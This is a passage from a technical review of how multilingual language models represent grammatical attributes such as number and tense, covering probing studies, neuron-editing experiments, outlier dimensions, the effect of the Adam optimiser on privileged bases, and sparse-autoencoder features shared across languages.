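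In Gemma, the agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by about 10%, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%, compared with 1% expected for random sets. The zeroing experiment used English sentences, so it doesn't show that the units shared by English and Russian matter in both languages.

A more direct test is to learn an intervention in one language and apply it in another. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this in four models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using learned directions instead of single dimensions. Interventions trained on number agreement in one language also changed the verb form in others, significantly more than in control tasks. A direction can combine many dimensions, so this result is compatible with little overlap between different languages' lists of individual units.

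### Shared dimensions during BLOOM's training

In zero-shot transfer, a model is trained on a task in one language and tested on it in another. Wang and colleagues expected the overlap to grow gradually during training, and transfer to improve with it. They could check this in BLOOM because its developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages.

Their 2024 study used BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, which had 6, 8 and 4 usable checkpoints respectively. For 13 languages, including French, Basque, Tamil and Vietnamese, they selected 50 dimensions per attribute with the Poisson version of the latent-variable probe. Unlike in the 43-language study, they chose the dimensions using validation words.

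Wang and colleagues first compared seven layers of the finished 560-million-parameter BLOOM model. Overlap was highest for number and gender, with peaks in layers 13 and 17 of 25. Averaged over layers, it was 15% for tense, 8% for mood and 7% for case. Random sets of 50 from this model's 1,024 dimensions share 4.9%, so case was barely above chance. For all 11 attributes, overlap dropped sharply in the last layer, where m-BERT and XLM-R still show considerable overlap. The researchers attribute this to the training task, because BLOOM's last layer predicts the next word, while m-BERT and XLM-R reproduce the word in the same position.

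They then followed number, gender and part of speech through the checkpoints, in layers 13 and 17. In the smallest model, the overlap nearly vanished at the last checkpoint, after 600,000 training steps. In the middle-sized model, it collapsed at 400,000 steps and later recovered. Only the largest model showed a steady rise, though a temporary drop could easily fall between four checkpoints. When the overlap collapsed in the two smaller models, most results in other languages were close to random guessing, and the models had also become worse in English.

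Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through bad configurations during training, and note that other researchers found a similar dip in XLM-R. They also say the checkpoint files could be faulty, which seems plausible because they had to discard several released checkpoints that duplicated others.

The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, but, as with the two sizes of XLM-R, random sets of dimensions also overlap more when the vectors are shorter. Such sets share only 3.3% of their dimensions in the middle-sized model and 2.4% in the largest.

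### Why the correlation does not show that sharing causes transfer

To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues trained every checkpoint on two tasks in English, part-of-speech tagging and XNLI. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested tagging in 11 other languages and XNLI in seven. The table gives the correlation between transfer and overlap, with p-values in parentheses. The "average" columns have one data point per checkpoint, and the "by language" columns have one for each test language at each checkpoint.

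| BLOOM model | XNLI, average | XNLI, by language | Tagging, average | Tagging, by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.81 (0.052) | 0.57 (< 0.001) | 0.94 (0.005) | 0.61 (< 0.001) |
| 1.1 billion | 0.80 (0.016) | 0.72 (< 0.001) | 0.83 (0.011) | 0.64 (< 0.001) |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 (0.605) | 0.57 (0.001) | 0.26 (0.742) | 0.53 (< 0.001) |

Wang and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism. Training on English adjusts the parts of the model that process English, and if Hindi depends on the same parts, the model improves at Hindi too. But the correlations would probably be much the same without this mechanism.

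A single collapsed checkpoint can create a strong correlation. Suppose five checkpoints have overlaps of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22%, and transfer scores of 62, 58, 60, 58 and 62. The correlation is zero, but adding one collapsed checkpoint with an overlap of 2% and a score of 35 raises it to 0.97. The two BLOOM models with high average correlations are the two that collapsed. In the model that did not collapse, the average correlations were weak and not significant, though four data points are too few to show much either way.

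The correlations by language have more data, but the points aren't independent. For XNLI, the smallest model supplies 42 of them, from seven languages at six checkpoints, and one bad checkpoint lowers seven at once, so the p-values are too low. The length of training also affects both overlap and transfer, since an early checkpoint is bad at nearly everything and later ones improve in many ways together. French is also closer to English than Tamil is, which could raise both its overlap and its transfer score even if neither affects the other.

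An intervention could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could disable the dimensions that English and Hindi share for number, then disable equally informative dimensions that they don't share, and compare how much transfer is lost in each case. A first step that would take much less work is to compare checkpoints, excluding the collapsed ones and controlling for training time.

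Another approach is to control the training. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* trained small GPT-2 models, each on one of 15 first languages, and introduced English at different points. It filtered out sentences that mix languages because they could help a model connect the two. The overlap of English grammar units across languages depended on the first language's distance from English, and this pattern was stronger when English came later. By disabling units, the researchers traced the first language's influence on English grammar to attention units in deep layers, which move information between words, rather than to feed-forward units, which process each word separately.

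### Editing units linked to a language

Most attempts to improve transfer by editing a model have targeted feed-forward units, and have chosen them by language instead of by grammatical attribute. They therefore test the sharing hypothesis only indirectly. A common way to choose units is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each unit, let $p_k$ be the probability that it is active on text in language $k$. The score is

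$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k, \qquad \tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'}}$$

A unit that is active equally often in every language gets the maximum score. One that is active on 60% of Hindi text and 1% of text in every other language gets a low score and counts as a Hindi unit.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English tasks. When testing the models in another language, they replaced the activations of that language's units with fixed values, such as their averages on Wikipedia text. In Llama, using the averages changed XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Question-answering scores changed far more. In Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell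 from 56% to 10% with units chosen by LAPE, but rose to 61% with units chosen by another method.

Fine-tuning the language units didn't help either, and randomly chosen units gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues think the task also depends on the language units, so setting them to fixed values overwrites activity it needs. Every fine-tuned version also trained the attention layers, and they think this was already enough to learn the task. However, they looked for language-specific units only in the feed-forward layers, and the GPT-2 ablations suggest that much of the influence between languages may arise in attention.

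*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports another null result. Amplifying the neurons did not improve performance on a commonsense reasoning test, even when the researchers had used the same test to identify them. The selection may have been unreliable because the test contains little text.

Gentler edits may work better. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer can improve when new activations are blended with the existing ones. It also reports that good transfer depends on keeping the languages' representations distinct, which counts against the idea that more sharing is always better. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), the important units are those that move a representation between a language's own region and a shared one. Many of these units are not specific to any language, so a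 search for language-specific units would miss them.

### Retraining them, and using the overlap to choose a language

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) report the clearest positive result in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*. For each of 12 languages with relatively little training text, such as Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, they continued training on up to 100 million tokens and updated only the weights attached to that language's LAPE units. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA is a popular method that trains small added matrices, and IA³ only rescales activations.

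| Weights trained | Share of model | Tasks in the 12 languages | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| All | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random units | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language units | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Training all the weights gave such poor results that the training settings probably suited only small updates, so the fairest comparison is with random units. The language units scored about three points higher than random units in the target languages and about four points higher on general tasks. Results varied a lot between models and languages. Maltese gained 21.5 points in Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, while Slovenian lost 2.4 points in Mistral Nemo.

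This result is compatible with that of Mondal and colleagues. They wanted a skill learned in English to transfer without training in the target language, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues supplied a large amount of text in that language. The gain shows that language-linked units are a good place to add knowledge of a language, but not that shared units transfer skills between languages.

*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* comes closer to using shared units, though it doesn't change them. It uses the units that two languages share to pick a third, "bridge" language to name in the prompt. Across 15 language pairs, this improved on prompts without a bridge or examples by an average of 6.02% in word translation and 5.25% in reading comprehension. Much of the benefit may come from having any bridge. Naming English raised Llama 3's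 accuracy on Arabic-to-Hebrew word translation from 47.0% to 64.5%, and the method chose English for nine of the 15 pairs in Llama.

These editing and retraining studies all chose units by how often or how strongly they activate, not with the Gaussian or latent-variable probe. Activation is easier to measure across the hundreds of thousands of feed-forward units in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The BLOOM study is still the main application of the latent-variable probe to a text-generating model, and the largest model it tested had 1.7 billion parameters.

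## Single dimensions or directions, and grammar across languages in later models

Counting shared dimensions only makes sense if a single coordinate is a meaningful unit. A model could instead store grammatical number or tense along a *direction*, a weighted combination of many coordinates. The number of dimensions that a probe needs, and the number that two languages share, would then depend partly on how the axes are oriented.

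### One direction on two sets of axes

Suppose singular and plural words are equally common and have two-dimensional vectors. Each group's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, with a variance of 1 on both dimensions and no correlation between them. The mean is (−1, 0) for singular and (1, 0) for plural. The first dimension alone predicts number with 84.1% accuracy and the second is useless for predicting it, so number looks as focal as it could be.

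Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees gives them new coordinates:

$$h'_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h'_2 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}$$

After the rotation, the averages are (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and the covariance is unchanged. Either coordinate alone reaches an accuracy of $\Phi(0.71) = 76.0\%$ and an NMI of 0.29, compared with 0.49 for the original first dimension. The same information now looks spread across the two coordinates, which together still reach 84.1% because reversing the rotation recovers the original vectors exactly.

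The effect is larger in long vectors. If this direction were spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each one alone would give 51.4% accuracy. A random rotation would spread it less evenly, and the best 50 coordinates would reach about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random 50. A search would therefore find dimensions that look special even if the axes were arbitrary.

Overlap between languages also depends on the axes. Suppose the plural average is (0.71, 0.71) in Spanish and (0.71, −0.71) in Finnish, and each language's singular average is at the opposite point. A probe needs both dimensions in either language, so the languages overlap completely. But a probe trained on Spanish adds the two coordinates. In Finnish that sum averages zero for both singular and plural, so the probe does no better than chance. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, a probe would need only one dimension for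 each language, and the two languages would share none.

The opposite error is less of a worry, because if two languages use exactly the same direction, with the same spread around it, their rankings will agree whatever axes are used, apart from noise.

Separately trained models seem to differ by something close to a rotation. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one language model's internal vector for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it into another model in place of that model's vector for "Germany". When this works, the second model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Across 12 models, median accuracy was 41%, compared with 55% when the inserted vector came from the receiving model itself. The experiment tested facts, not grammar, but it suggests that models can represent similar content on unrelated axes. Languages within one model share the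 same axes, so their coordinates can at least be compared.

### Whether a transformer's axes are special

m-BERT, XLM-R and most newer language models are transformers. Their layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a running vector for each word piece that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its axes should be arbitrary. Layers read and write the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, build the reverse rotation into the matrices, and get a model with identical outputs. A typical feature should then spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size on each.

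Elhage and colleagues tested whether the axes in a real model are arbitrary by measuring kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the axes were arbitrary, a vector's coordinates should resemble draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, and in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions reached values above 6 or below −6. After a random rotation of the same vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

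To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first replaced the model's normalisation step, which rescales each vector, with a version that treats all axes alike. The tails stayed just as heavy. They then rotated a finished model, and its loss barely changed, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3, so a model doesn't need special axes to perform well. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm.

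Unlike ordinary gradient descent, Adam takes a path through training that depends on the choice of axes, because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along it, but Adam takes equally large steps on both axes. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam follows it exactly.

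Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed at that value with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps. This is convincing for a tiny model, but in larger ones normalisation probably contributes too. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that removing the standard normalisation layers reduces extreme dimensions, as does replacing Adam with algorithms that don't adapt each coordinate separately. It also reports that these remedies work in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

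The choice of training algorithm may also matter for newer models. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but whose weights inside the attention layers differed by a rotation. With Adam, the two models in a pair diverged from the first step. Muon, a newer algorithm, preserves this equivalence, and its pairs diverged only later, as rounding errors accumulated. Singh's analysis doesn't cover the residual stream, but it would be worth checking whether models trained with Muon have less distinctive axes there.

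BERT's axes are also special because normalisation multiplies each dimension by its own learned gain and adds its own learned bias. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) describes how every BERT layer applies this step just before its output, so the vectors given to probes have just had each coordinate adjusted separately. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces new extreme dimensions in later models such as LLaMA-13B to this learned rescaling.

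These results don't show that grammar lines up with the axes, because a few coordinates can have extreme values while tense still lies along an oblique direction. One could test this by applying one random rotation to the m-BERT vectors of all languages and repeating the search. If reaching the same accuracy then takes many more dimensions, and languages share fewer of them, the model's own axes matter for grammar. If little changes, the original counts mostly reflect directions that would give similar counts on any axes.

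### Outlier dimensions and overlap

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with an extreme value on most inputs. Its average is usually required to be at least three standard deviations from those of the other dimensions. Such a dimension looks similar in every language, so it could produce overlap that has little to do with grammar.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of m-BERT and XLM-R, using Wikipedia text in English, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese and Swahili. They measured how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity of random word pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In XLM-R, one dimension accounted for 88–90% of the average similarity in every language. In m-BERT, no dimension accounted for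 more than 4.1%, and they found no major outliers.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in m-BERT. Unlike Rajaee and Pilehvar, they used the version that distinguishes capital letters. They also averaged the vectors within each sentence, which makes outliers easier to detect. The table gives the largest outlier in each case. The middle-layer figures come from a collection of translated sentences and the last-layer figures from Wikipedia.

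| Model and layer | Dimension | Average value | Contribution to average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, layer 8 | 588 | −15.18 | 0.77 of 0.92 |
| XLM-R, last layer | 588 | 17.86 | 0.89 of 0.99 |
| m-BERT, layer 8 | 227 | −11.64 | 0.39 of 0.73 |
| m-BERT, last layer | 423 | −1.97 | 0.03 of 0.61 |

The two papers disagree less than it seems, because m-BERT's large outliers are in its middle layer and the outliers in its last layer are mild. The 43-language study used last layers, so outliers are a more serious concern for its XLM-R results. Antverg and Belinkov found the high overlap between Spanish and French in layer 7 of m-BERT, next to the layer with the large outliers. But each outlier can add only one dimension to the overlap between two languages, so a few outliers can't explain an overlap of 70 dimensions.

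The same reasoning limits their effect in the 43-language study. Suppose the probe selects the same $o$ dimensions in every language and picks the rest of its 50 at random. Two languages then share

$$o + \frac{(50-o)^2}{768-o}$$

dimensions on average. XLM-R has two outliers in its last layer, and $o = 2$ gives 5.0, compared with 3.3 by chance and about 10 in the study. Even if the probe always selected both, they would explain only about a quarter of the excess. It would take about eight such dimensions to explain all of it.

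There may be eight, counting dimensions that are large but not extreme. Hämmerl and colleagues listed the ten largest dimensions of XLM-R's layer 8 for each of 36 languages and found only 18 different ones in total, whereas random lists would contain about 290. So the largest dimensions are almost the same across languages, even before grammar is considered.

A probe would not necessarily favour these dimensions, since a coordinate that is always 18 predicts nothing. But earlier work that Hämmerl and colleagues discuss links outliers to word frequency, and singular nouns tend to be more common than plural ones, so a dimension that varies with frequency could help predict number in many languages. The mean-difference ranking ignores scale, so it could also favour these dimensions by chance. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and each value of the attribute has 200 words, the two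 averages will often differ by around 1 even when the dimension has no information about the attribute.

Neither paper tested grammatical attributes, so this explanation remains open. Like any explanation based on a general pool of dimensions, it doesn't easily account for the gap between number and mood. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, removing the largest dimensions and counting again would settle much of the question.

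Outliers also complicate experiments that set dimensions to zero. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to control the scale of the other dimensions. If 767 entries of a vector have size 1 and one has size 100, dividing by the root mean square shrinks the 767 to about 0.27. Zeroing the outlier would make them nearly four times larger at the next normalisation. The resulting damage could appear in every language even if the outlier encodes no grammar.

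### Shared grammar when the unit is a direction

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared directions instead of shared coordinates. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

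Each $v_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. Most activities are zero for any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. A count of shared features depends on the dictionary but, unlike a count of shared dimensions, not on the axes, because rotating $x$ rotates every direction with it and leaves the activities unchanged.

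They studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a logistic regression on vectors from layer 16, summed over the words of a sentence. They estimated how strongly each feature influenced the classifier's output and kept the 32 with the most influence. The estimate multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a feature by the change in that feature between two inputs, so one calculation covers all features.

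The overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 32 features with that score share about 21. By the same measure, two sets of 50 dimensions that share 10 would score only 11%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Overlap was again greatest for concepts that many languages have, such as number, and was similar in the two models. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for m-BERT, because 50% is a maximum, not an average, and these classifiers judged whole sentences instead of single words.

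Brinkmann and colleagues also compared the multilingual features of different concepts, which the 43-language study did not do, and found an average overlap of 13.9%. The highest overlap they discuss is 40.6%, for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages mark with a single ending. This suggests that most multilingual features are specific to a concept, although the overlap could still include a feature for general sentence properties.

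The dictionary may exaggerate how much the languages share features. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so learning a feature that is active only in Turkish would do little to reduce the training loss. The Turkish part of a vector would then be represented by features learned from English, or left in the error term. They checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct other languages well, which makes this less worrying. A dictionary trained on equal amounts of each language would be a stronger test.

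When they then removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the classifiers' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend heavily on a small set of features that many languages share. But the researchers chose those features for their influence on the same classifiers, so this is only weak evidence of what the language model itself uses.

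Brinkmann and colleagues tried to change the grammar of sentences as Llama 3 translated them between English, French, German and Turkish, either by turning present tense into past or by changing number or gender. For each value of interest, they picked one multilingual feature and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activity, with 64 examples per setting. A single feature was often enough to change the intended concept and rarely changed the others, but for some concepts one feature usually wasn't enough.

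This is better causal evidence of sharing than a count of features, because the same feature worked in several languages. However, the researchers chose features by hand and tuned their strength for each concept and language, using values beyond those the model normally produces. Some outputs were degenerate. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on the text the model generated, so recognising a plural and producing one may not rely on the same features.

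The result fits with Boguraev and colleagues' finding that learned directions transfer between languages, and it may explain why Mueller and colleagues found so few shared units in m-BERT and XGLM. If two languages use nearly the same direction, but it is spread over many coordinates, their top-30 lists can still be mostly different. This is only a possible explanation, since the models and tasks also differ.

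In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported multilingual features that also generalise to images, but they did not test grammar.

### The neurons of 2026 are different units

In late 2026, several researchers argued that learned dictionaries may be unnecessary because a network's own neurons are already understandable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated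 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promotes the word "John" in response to a question about who wrote a certain Gospel and also to one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A description based only on what activates the neuron would miss this shared effect.

It would be easy to read this as support for counting shared dimensions, since the probing papers also call their dimensions neurons. But these are units in the middle of a feed-forward layer, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, state explicitly. The probes studied the vectors that come out of a whole layer. A feed-forward layer updates the residual stream $h$ as

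$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe. A neuron thus adds a direction to the stream, and that direction can involve every coordinate. A neuron that signals plurals perfectly could leave the layer's output looking entirely dispersed to a dimension search.

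There is also much more reason to treat the axes of feed-forward neurons as special than those of the residual stream, which are mostly a by-product of training. The feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its output depends on the choice of axes. For example, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

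Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models squeeze extra features into the residual stream as nearly perpendicular directions but don't do so in the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would cause too much interference. If a residual stream of 768 dimensions holds thousands of features, most dimensions have to take part in many of them. The same model could then have clean neurons and residual-stream dimensions that are uninformative on their own.

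Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This finding is more relevant to the studies by Mondal and colleagues and by Gurgurov and colleagues than to the m-BERT probes, because the units those studies selected for particular languages were feed-forward neurons. It also suggests that one might be able to compare languages without a learned dictionary. One could find the neurons that respond to plurals in each language and compare the directions they write, so that two different neurons with the same effect would count as agreement.

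The lists of neurons could be long, though. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, but kept all of its always-active shared neurons. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss equally small. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A list of the top 30 or 50 neurons that covers much of what a small model uses for grammatical number could miss most of what a large model uses.
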